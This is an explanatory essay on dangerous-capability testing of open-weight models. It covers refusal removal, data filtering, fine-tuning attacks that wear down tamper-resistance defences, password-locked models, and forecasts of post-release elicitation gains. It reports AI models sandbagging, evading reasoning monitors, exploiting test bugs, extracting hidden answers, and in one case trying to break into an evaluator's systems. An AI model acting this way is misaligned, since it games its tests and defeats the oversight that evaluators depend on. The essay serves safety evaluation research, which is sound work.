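Few developers try to remove a model's refusals before testing it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no public sign that Meta or Alibaba had done so for the Llama and Qwen models they examined. They also published software that anyone can use to measure the capabilities a model's refusals hide.

They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Asking real questions about weapons and publishing the right answers would be dangerous in itself, so they estimate these capabilities by multiplying two numbers:

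$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on harmless multiple-choice questions related to weapons. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to answer.

For biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from below 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, then at 95% compliance the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81, while nearly all the original models scored below 0.05 at every size. The gap between the original models and those without safeguards widened as the models grew, and the same happened with Qwen-2.5.

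Because this gap comes from refusals, it doesn't show that larger models gain more from training in a dangerous skill. But it does mean that a test with refusals in place becomes more misleading as models grow, because the score stays near zero while the models' knowledge increases. Removing refusals by fine-tuning also made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The loss was smaller for larger models, and another way of removing refusals avoided it almost entirely.

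The multiplication is crude because a model might know the answers to harmless questions but fail at the dangerous ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. The accuracy scores may also overstate what the models know. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology benchmark. The smallest model's 55% may thus reflect little real knowledge, and knowledge could rise more steeply with model size than the scores do.

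### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer can release a model with nothing dangerous for attackers to extract. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and put some back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

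The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but no better than chance on a version of the biology test that makes guessing harder. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked them by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the filtered-out subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences. Many earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps.

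O'Brien and colleagues are not sure that is enough. The attack is small in absolute terms, since each run took about 17 hours on two chips, which is trivial beside the millions of dollars that OpenAI's study allowed for. Anyone able to do 100 steps can probably do thousands. The researchers are more hopeful that the cost of good training data will hold attackers back, because the set they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. It is unknown how much of that material an attacker would need.

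The defence has a more immediate weakness, because outsiders can supply the information that filtering removed. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the material, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker if the person could not have understood the material without help.

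Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the model from using the abstracts. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, so larger ones might behave differently. Filtering is suited to knowledge found in a limited set of documents. It would probably be less effective against hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill that no developer wants to remove.

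### Defences that wore off with more training

Other researchers leave the knowledge in and try to make the model resist harmful fine-tuning. Some of these defences are meant to keep the model from learning to comply with harmful requests. Others are meant to make harmful training wreck its general abilities, so that it is useless to the attacker. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 such methods and tested six on four open models.

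The researchers used a simple attack. They trained the model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, going through the set three times and measuring the model at 21 points along the way. They did this at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. A grading model scored the usefulness of the answers to new harmful requests from 0 to 1.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37. For Llama 3.1 at the highest training speed, the defences made practically no difference by the end of training. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

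However, even a small increase counts as "more harmful than at release", and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, worked on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended model scored only 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. In some other runs, the attack also reduced general ability. Qwen3 with VAA became more harmful, but its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Each run was done only once, with one set of harmful examples, and the scores measure compliance with harmful requests rather than skill at building weapons.

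These defences fail in the same way as the broken data releases. Netflix altered a few ratings and the Census Bureau swapped some households, each to guard against certain attacks, and neither could take back what it published. The developer of a defended model also has to choose its defence before the attacker acts. Zloczower and colleagues show that every method they reviewed assumes a limited attacker, for example one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. The real attacker sees the finished release and then decides how long to train. Training the defence for longer doesn't solve this, because the attacker can train for longer too. None of these defences has a guarantee like that of differential privacy.

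These defences failed under more of the same attack rather than a new technique, so a longer test before release would have revealed most of the failures. In this respect the developer is better placed than the Census Bureau was. Zloczower and colleagues recommend continuing the attack well past the budget the defence was designed for, tracking general ability as well as harmfulness, and running the same attack on an undefended copy. Their own longest run was also limited, so they cannot say whether VAA on Zephyr would have survived a longer one.

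## Where testers fall short, and where tests overstate the danger

A longer attack would have exposed the weaknesses in most of those defences before release, but outside testers seldom have time for one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often give outside testers days rather than weeks. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In three weeks or less, a team can run existing benchmarks and try the usual prompts, but it usually can't design a new test, build a scaffold to suit the model or repeat the runs that went wrong.

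Some testers get even less time. The blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. An AI model compiled miclchen's list and miclchen only spot-checked it, but the list quotes developers' documents.

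Open releases can move just as fast. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which left outsiders 11 days to test the model before then. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published only a preliminary result, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Before a release, most outside testers can prompt the model and read its answers, but they can't fine-tune it as an attacker with the weights could. Once the weights are public, testers have full access and as much time as they like, but their findings come too late to stop the release.

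### Standard settings

Testers who track progress need to test every model the same way, so AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold. Developers testing their own models have more freedom. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting to get an upper bound.

The reasoning setting can matter much less than the scaffold. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games, in two scaffolds. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own minimal scaffold. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, in OpenAI's scaffold, which kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's scaffold with reasoning switched off.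 The puzzles are harmless, and a gap this large may be unusual. But OpenAI's scaffold used only features that any developer could call, so a tester who used only the minimal scaffold could have missed more than a third of the score that was already achievable with existing tools.

AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open models, but that statement calls for caution because nobody has measured the difference. In the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long task. If it lost its way, a better scaffold might help it continue.

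Many developers don't say how hard they tried to draw out a model's capabilities during testing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, compared what eight companies had reported about these efforts for one leading model each.

| Developer and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after failures, versions without refusals |
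| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompting, versions without refusals |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks, tools, scaffolds, prompting |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.AI, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

The three companies that reported their methods had all kept these models' weights private. Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 were open-weight releases, for which good elicitation matters most. A company may have done work that it didn't report, but outsiders then cannot judge how far its scores fall short. OpenAI's report did not specify which tests used its scaffolds, prompts and specially trained versions.

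### Stand-in tasks and scarce experts

The most dangerous abilities are the hardest to test directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model had reached "Critical", the level above High, in biology. In one test, which used unpublished laboratory results, the model had to predict how mutations would change the activity of a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI's provisional threshold was 0.60, set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

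The gap is reassuring only if the threshold is right, and only expert judgement connects 0.60 on this task with the ability to design something dangerous. OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to set. If the experts set it too high, a dangerous model could pass as safe, and if they set it too low, the test would raise a false alarm. Better elicitation would not fix either mistake.

Experts are scarce in cybersecurity tests too. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models.

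### Models locked with a password

A model may also perform below its ability even with a large budget and good tools, for example because its training taught it to imitate mediocre answers. Researchers know of few natural cases, so in 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created some deliberately:

1. They took a fairly capable model, such as a DeepSeek programming model with 7 billion parameters, and a much weaker one.
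2. They trained the capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weaker model when it did not.
3. They tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

The researchers tried prompting the model with worked examples, simple jailbreaks and guesses at the password, but only guesses very close to the real password raised the score. A tester who relied on prompts would have reported roughly the weaker model's ability.

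Fine-tuning worked far better. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject could also unlock others, even those behind a different password.

When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on poor answers from an older Llama model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed well below their full ability, however many examples they saw. Reinforcement learning without any examples recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, provided that the model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. But in mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a right answer to reinforce.

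After an open release, an attacker with a few answers from a newer model might unlock an ability that a tester with only mediocre solutions had missed.

Natural cases may be harder to unlock than these. The researchers had usually trained the strong behaviour into the model just before hiding it, which probably made it easier to recover. In a simpler experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The study also doesn't cover what tools or long training runs could add.

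### Models that recognise a test

A model could also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Recent models often recognise tests. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples from behavioural tests, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

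A model can recognise a test without sandbagging on it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected by the monitors that read its reasoning, but this was in trials that pushed the model to evade them. The result shows that Astra can sandbag, but it is not evidence that Astra did so in its ordinary capability tests.

### When a test can set an upper limit

Redwood Research sets out the conditions under which a test score would be an upper limit on what a model can do. One is that the testers, who stand in for future attackers, must be at least as good as those attackers at getting results out of the model. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to use a model. Comparing labour and skill can support an upper limit, as long as the model and the methods available for using it stay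 the same.

An open release does not meet that requirement, because outsiders keep improving their scaffolds and training methods. Redwood doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". It suggests forecasting the improvements or repeating the test as methods advance. If the weights are open, a developer can use repeated tests to warn defenders but can't undo the release.

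Redwood also argues that lone attackers mostly depend on methods that others have published, which testers can read too. A good team that keeps testing could therefore stay ahead of lone attackers, though perhaps not of a state with its own researchers.

The other condition concerns the model. Testers may try to train away whatever makes it underperform, but this only works if the model also underperforms during training, and the training penalises it for this and lasts long enough. Human examples can be a poor guide for this training. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as humans did, so training a model to work like a person could remove a strategy that suits it better.

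Redwood considered targeted sandbagging unlikely in the models available at the time, partly because they could barely reason about deceiving a tester. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra have weakened that argument, and developers now need to show that their elicitation would overcome sandbagging.

### Why scores can exaggerate the danger

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, because public benchmarks, or the facts needed to solve them, end up in training data. Even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, in which models must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published flaw.

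OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memorization may have raised the original score, but it can't explain that result.

Models also cheat. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, at a 50% success rate. The model exploited bugs in the tests and, in one case, extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

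| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. With the cheating attempts left out, the uncertainty range ran from 13 hours to 11,400.

In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated them. Testers with a three-day window don't have time for this manual review.

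Some cheating should be taken seriously, though. Finding the answer online takes little hacking ability, but a model that breaks into the testing software has shown the kind of skill that worries people. During one faulty AISI test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

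Test networks are often easier to attack than real ones. In the test networks AISI used to compare open and closed models, no defenders respond to the attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with a foothold inside the network, whereas a real attacker would have to get in first and could be thrown out halfway through. This objection is weaker for the strongest closed models, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into AISI's better-defended network, but it still applies to AISI's results for open models.

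Time horizons can also make people overconfident about what a model can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's software tasks as contrived and its sample of human participants as small and biased. A model with a 10-hour horizon has managed tasks of a certain kind that took the participants about 10 hours, but it may not be able to do every 10-hour job in a messy workplace.

Even an accurate score measures only part of what an attacker needs. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, SecureBio gave full marks for the first time, to one of GPT-6 Astra's answers. Its expert reviewers then questioned how efficient and reliable the method was, and left open whether it would work in practice. An attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill and time to recover from mistakes, none of which the test supplied.

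### Which way the error runs

Tests probably understate a model's ability when testers leave its refusals in place, rely on prompts, or use a small budget and an off-the-shelf scaffold. The error is likely to be largest for tasks such as hacking, where an attacker can check whether each attempt worked, and for models whose developers did little to train the skill. It should be smaller for a thoroughly trained and tested release like gpt-oss.

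Tests are more likely to overstate the danger when the questions are old and public, when nobody has read the transcripts, or when the score counts the best of many attempts but a real target would allow only one. They are especially likely to overstate harm when they cover only the planning of an attack that also requires difficult physical work.

These errors do not necessarily cancel out. A test can underestimate a model's biology knowledge and still lead people to overestimate how many attackers could use it. Leaked questions inflate a score only when the test is run, but elicitation keeps improving after an open release, so a score that was somewhat too high at launch can later become too low. However, defences may improve over the same period.

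## Modelling what attackers extract as time passes

After testing a model, a developer still has to judge how much more outsiders will extract from it, and how soon. The broken data releases show why attackers can extract more every year from a file that never changes. That explanation fits open weights well in some respects and badly in others.

### Matching the parts

| Data release | Open-weight release |
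|---|---|
| Published records or tables | Published weights |
| A named person's private facts | A dangerous ability |
| Removing names, swapping records | Training the model to refuse |
| Leaving out a sensitive column | Filtering the training data |
| Auxiliary information | Tools, scaffolds, training examples and other models |
| Matching methods | Elicitation methods |
| Reviewer before publication | Tester before release |

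The reviewer and the tester are in nearly the same position. Both try the attacks they know on something they will soon no longer control, and their results depend on the methods available at the time.

Auxiliary information takes more forms for a model than for a dataset. Someone with old weights can add a web browser, a scaffold, a set of worked solutions, or training examples written by a newer model. Like voter lists and film ratings, these mostly come from people who had no attack in mind. Meta could not have tested Llama 2 with examples from GPT-4 Turbo because that model did not exist yet, just as Netflix could not have searched film ratings that nobody had posted yet.

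### Where the comparison fails

Once Sweeney had linked the record to William Weld, she knew his diagnosis, which was a fixed fact, and she could have learned nothing more from that entry with any later technique. A model's abilities, however, come in degrees. A model might complete two-hour hacking tasks at release and five-hour tasks a year later, so there is no single day on which the weights "break". Anyone modelling the process has to track how much ability attackers can extract as that amount grows.

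The limit on what an attacker can extract is also less clear for model weights than for hospital records. Better matching can't produce a diagnosis that the hospital never recorded, but a browser or a newer model adds knowledge that didn't come from the old weights. At some point, the old weights contribute so little that the attacker might as well use the newer model alone.

Attackers' later gains also matter less for released models than for released data, because newer open models may already offer the same ability, whereas a person re-identified from a dataset stays exposed.

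Developers have one advantage over data publishers because they can measure an ability again by running this year's scaffold on last year's weights. The Census Bureau could also repeat known attacks on its own tables, but no publisher can obtain all the auxiliary information that attackers hold privately, whereas most elicitation methods are public. Repeated tests of the same weights could therefore show a trend, while the history of data releases provides only a few dates.

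### A simple formula

The time horizon is a convenient measure of ability here. Suppose a pre-release test found a horizon of *H*₀ with *N*₀ tokens per task. A simple model of the horizon *t* years later is:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times \left(\frac{N_t}{N_0}\right)^{a} \times E(t)$$

*N*ₜ is the number of tokens an attacker can afford per task by time *t*, and *a* is how strongly the horizon responds to extra tokens. *E*(*t*) is the factor by which better methods have raised the horizon. It starts at 1 and jumps whenever someone finds a method that works. Multiplying the two factors is convenient but probably overstates their combined effect.

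### Cheaper computing

AISI's hacking tests give a rough value for *a*. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If the horizon follows a power law between those points, then:

$$a = \frac{\ln(14/2)}{\ln(50/2.5)} = \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20} \approx 0.65$$

With an exponent of 0.65, using ten times as many tokens multiplies the horizon by 10^0.65, or about 4.5. Data from the one model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours give an exponent of 0.60, so the same tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the horizon by about 4.

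If an attacker's budget buys 5 million tokens per target when the weights are released, a tenfold fall in price raises that to 50 million and the horizon from about 3 hours to 14. That is still within the range AISI tested, but a second tenfold fall goes beyond it, and the forecast then depends on the shape of the curve. The table compares the power law with a logarithmic curve, on which every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of hours.

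| Tokens per task | Power law | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| 500 million (extrapolated) | 62 hours | 23 hours |
| 5 billion (extrapolated) | 280 hours | 32 hours |

Both curves pass through the two known points. METR (2026) describes both patterns in a review of ways to measure ability, and adds that some tasks may follow neither.

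Extra tokens may bring smaller gains than the power law predicts. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that cost at first rises in proportion to a task's length, because longer tasks contain more work. Each model then reaches a point where extra tokens help less and less. AISI's exponent of 0.65 could be the average of a steep stretch and a flat one, in which case the next tenfold increase in tokens would bring much less than a factor of 4.5.

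A model's curve can flatten because the model has reached the limit of its skill or because it has nearly finished the test. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off within the tested range. Sonnet seemed to lack the skill to go further, so more tokens would probably not have helped it. Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps and might have kept improving on a harder test.

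In AISI's comparison of task length with the fewest tokens any model needed, tokens rise with human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. Ten times the tokens should then be enough for tasks at least ten times as long, more than the 4.5 times above. Both results can be right, because the success that used the fewest tokens shows what a task needs when things go well, whereas a horizon also reflects a model's failures. But AISI's own round examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one. Taken literally, they imply that a task 60 times as long takes 1,000 times the tokens, which puts *a* at about 0.6. The true value of *a* remains uncertain even within the tested range.

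AISI's horizons also come from closed models, which attackers can't download, and open models may respond differently to extra tokens. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares the two sizes of gpt-oss at their low, medium and high reasoning settings. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. No single value of *a* is likely to fit every open model and every kind of task.

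### How fast the price falls for old weights

Most published estimates of how fast AI prices fall are too high to apply to a single released model. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year. That figure is based on the cheapest model that reaches the score at any given time, which is often a newer and more efficient one. Someone who keeps using the same weights benefits only from cheaper chips and better software for running the model.

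*The Price of Progress* (2025) separates some of these effects. It estimates algorithmic progress by taking the price trend for open-weight models, which many companies can compete to host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. For a model with fixed weights, the more relevant effects are the fall in hardware prices and any algorithmic improvement that speeds up an existing model.

Hardware alone can still bring a large change. According to NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models*, companies that host open models cut their cost per token by up to a factor of ten when they moved from its Hopper chips to the later Blackwell ones. This is a seller's best case, and an attacker might save much less. If attackers got the full saving, the budget part of the formula would rise by a factor of 4.5. A group with ten times the money could get the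 same increase without waiting for new hardware.

### Rare methods and many searchers

Some gains depend on finding an unusual set-up, such as a particular prompt, a way of splitting up the task or a mixture of training examples. Suppose one in every 1,000 set-ups that people might try would unlock a large gain. The chance that *n* independent tries all miss it is:

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1 - 0.001)^n$$

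A test team that tries 300 set-ups misses the gain with probability 0.74. If outsiders try 10,000 set-ups after release, the probability that they all miss it is only 0.00005. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts at one task, but finding a lucky method has larger consequences than solving one task, because the method helps everyone who has the weights once someone publishes it.

After 300 failures, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one set-up in 100 would work. If one in 100 did work, all 300 tries would still fail about 5% of the time. The team would need about 3,000 tries to rule out a success rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence.

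If outsiders tried 1,000 new set-ups a month, the chance that nobody had found the method would be 37% after one month and 5% after three. Nobody has counted how many set-ups people try, and the number could be tiny for an unpopular model.

The weakest assumption here is that tries are independent. If ten thousand people run the same published scaffold, their runs effectively count as one try. If nine tries in ten repeat earlier ones, then 10,000 tries include only 1,000 new ones, and the chance of finding the method drops from near certainty to 63%. But experienced people start with set-ups that worked on similar models instead of searching at random, which can shorten the search a great deal.

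People searching for better methods must also be able to tell when one has worked. That is much harder in biology than in hacking, so people who found a better method for biology might never know it.

Cheaper computing and wider search reinforce each other. One measure METR reviews is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a success costs $10,000 on average. If the price of an attempt then falls tenfold, a success costs $1,000, even though the model is no better at the task.

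### Compute-equivalent gain

Testers can't find a method that depends on tools or models that don't exist yet, however hard they search. To forecast such methods, people need a way to compare their effects, but a ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark is hard to compare with the same gain on a programming benchmark.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used training compute as the common unit. They calculated what they call the compute-equivalent gain:

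1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, and measure its performance with the new technique.
2. Estimate how much training compute, *C′*, a similar model would need to perform as well without the technique.
3. Divide *C′* by *C*.

For example, OpenAI researchers trained a second model to judge answers to school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each problem, and the judge picked the best. This beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times.

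| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
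| A judge that picks among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, while the one-off training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures cover methods up to 2023, so they don't indicate how much a new technique would add today. But they show that a small group could at the time get improvements that would otherwise have required a much larger training run by a developer.

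Three of the five techniques in the table make the model use far more tokens, so some of their gain belongs in the budget part of the formula. A forecaster who also puts the whole gain into *E* counts that share twice.

The unit has other problems. A high gain can mean that the technique works well, or only that extra training compute does little for that task. One estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics for fine-tuning combined with voting, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible. They took their data from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tasks on which their own technique did well.

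The gain may also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes this point about improved training algorithms, where a multiplier measured at one level of compute may not hold at another.

### SaferAI's forecast

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn such figures into a yearly rate. They did this work for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment. They wanted to estimate what a model released in one year could do with the techniques of later years, because anyone judging an open release or a stolen model needs that estimate.

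They listed techniques from 2020 to 2023 and gave each a rough gain for an "average task". They sorted the techniques into five groups: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and training data. Within each group they guessed how far each new technique added to the earlier ones. They then combined the groups, starting with the largest gain, *C*₀:

$$G = C_0 \times C_1^{M} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}$$

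*M* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how well the groups' gains combine. At 1 the gains multiply, and at 0 only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, so two groups with gains of 100 and 10 would have a combined gain of about 400 instead of 1,000.

With that value, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. Other values they thought defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, gave yearly growth of between 4 and 40 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Anthropic informally estimated a threefold yearly gain from the same kind of technique. Over three years, threefold yearly growth compounds to 27 times, and tenfold growth to 1,000 times.

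The total is even more sensitive to *M* than the yearly rate is. Their final group gains were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. For these gains, the formula gives a total of about 1,200 with *M* at 0.3, about 45,000 at 0.6, and 2.4 million at 0.8.

One of their examples suggests that even the middle figure, 45,000, is too high for some models. They think it is practically impossible for added techniques to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, match GPT-4 at competitive programming. That limits GPT-2's possible gain on this task to less than 10,000.

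Lifland and colleagues conclude that the data are insufficient and that forecasters need experiments. They ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and it rests partly on guesswork. The historical record also mixes base models and budgets, because researchers tend to try new techniques on new models and later techniques used more run-time compute. Both kinds of mixing could make the yearly rate look higher than it would be for one set of weights on a fixed budget. Techniques that they missed or couldn't measure would make the estimate too low.

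Their list also predates one of the largest recent changes, training models to reason at length before answering. Ruiloba Portilla puts its compute-equivalent gain at about 10 on certain benchmarks. Muennighoff's group then showed that outsiders could add something similar to an existing open model in 26 minutes of training. A forecaster in 2023 might have predicted the average rate correctly without foreseeing this technique.

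### Why gains may not multiply

Two techniques often fix the same failures. Suppose a model fails 40 tasks because it loses track of its plan. One scaffold fixes 30 of these failures, and another also fixes 30. Together they can fix at most 40, and only 30 if both fix the same ones.

AlphaCode, a programming model from Google DeepMind, provides one of the few public records of techniques added one after another. Its developers applied six to a version with a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Most of the improvement came from two techniques, and three of them slightly lowered the score. Multiplying six separately reported gains would have given a much higher forecast.

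Gains don't always overlap, though. Lifland and colleagues expected little benefit from combining two agent designs, ReAct and LATS, because LATS seemed to have replaced ReAct. On a question-answering benchmark, they estimated gains of about 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and 1,800 for both together, slightly more than the product of the two separate gains. All three estimates rest on a crude extrapolation, so they are better evidence that combinations can surprise people than evidence of how large the gains are.

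### Why gains may level off

Some improvements happen only once. For example, after people have learned to take a majority vote among a model's answers, there may not be a much better way to vote. Davidson and colleagues expected progress to last longer in tools, training data and agent design, where each version can build on the previous one.

The weights may also limit what attackers can extract. Zhang and colleagues estimated the highest scores that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on a test of broad knowledge, where larger models kept a clear advantage. These gains come partly from new base models with better training, so a fixed set of weights must have gained less. But the difference between the two tests suggests that a small model's lack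 of knowledge is harder to make up for than its lack of reasoning skill.

More run-time compute can replace only some of the missing training. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with a tenth of the compute could match the score of better-trained models on a set of hard science questions by using more tokens. The reported increase is about 25-fold, but the two token counts given for it, 111,300 and 1.6 million, differ only 14-fold. Beyond a certain budget, extra tokens stopped helping.

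For these reasons, a constant yearly multiplier poorly describes how much attackers can extract from fixed weights over a long period. A curve that rises quickly and then flattens is more plausible, perhaps with sudden steps when someone finds a new technique. Nobody has measured how high that curve goes for a dangerous ability.

### Why broken data releases can't give a rate

To estimate a rate, we have to divide the number of breaks by the total time that all releases, broken or not, were open to attack. The delays in the table of broken data releases can't fill the gap on their own, because they cover only the releases that were broken.

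Suppose six releases lasted 24 years in total before someone broke them. Those six cases alone give an estimate of one break every four years per release. Now add 94 releases that nobody has broken in ten years each. The estimate becomes six breaks in 964 years, or about one every 160 years. The estimated risk has fallen about 40-fold, even though the delays in the six broken cases haven't changed.

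Even a full count of releases would not be enough, because many of the years since those releases may have passed without a serious attack. The right unit would be something like serious attempts, which nobody has recorded.

Published work on AI models has the same bias. Researchers write papers about raising a model's score from 30% to 92%, but seldom about the month they spent on a model that didn't improve. Llama 2's gains in mathematics show what can happen to a set of weights, but they are no better a guide to the average model than the Netflix ratings are to the average dataset.

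### Measurements that would calibrate the model

The most useful experiment would be to retest several open models every few months, with their weights unchanged, using whatever methods had become available. The tasks would have to stay secret so that later training data didn't include the answers. Even two or three years of results would show whether *E* grows by a steady factor, flattens or jumps.

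Each round would also need to include some old methods and token budgets. Testers could run the new methods with the old budget, and the old methods with a larger one, to see how much of each gain comes from extra tokens. Lifland and colleagues suggest running many combinations of techniques on the same benchmarks, since code for many of the techniques is freely available. This would replace their guessed value of *M* with a measured one.

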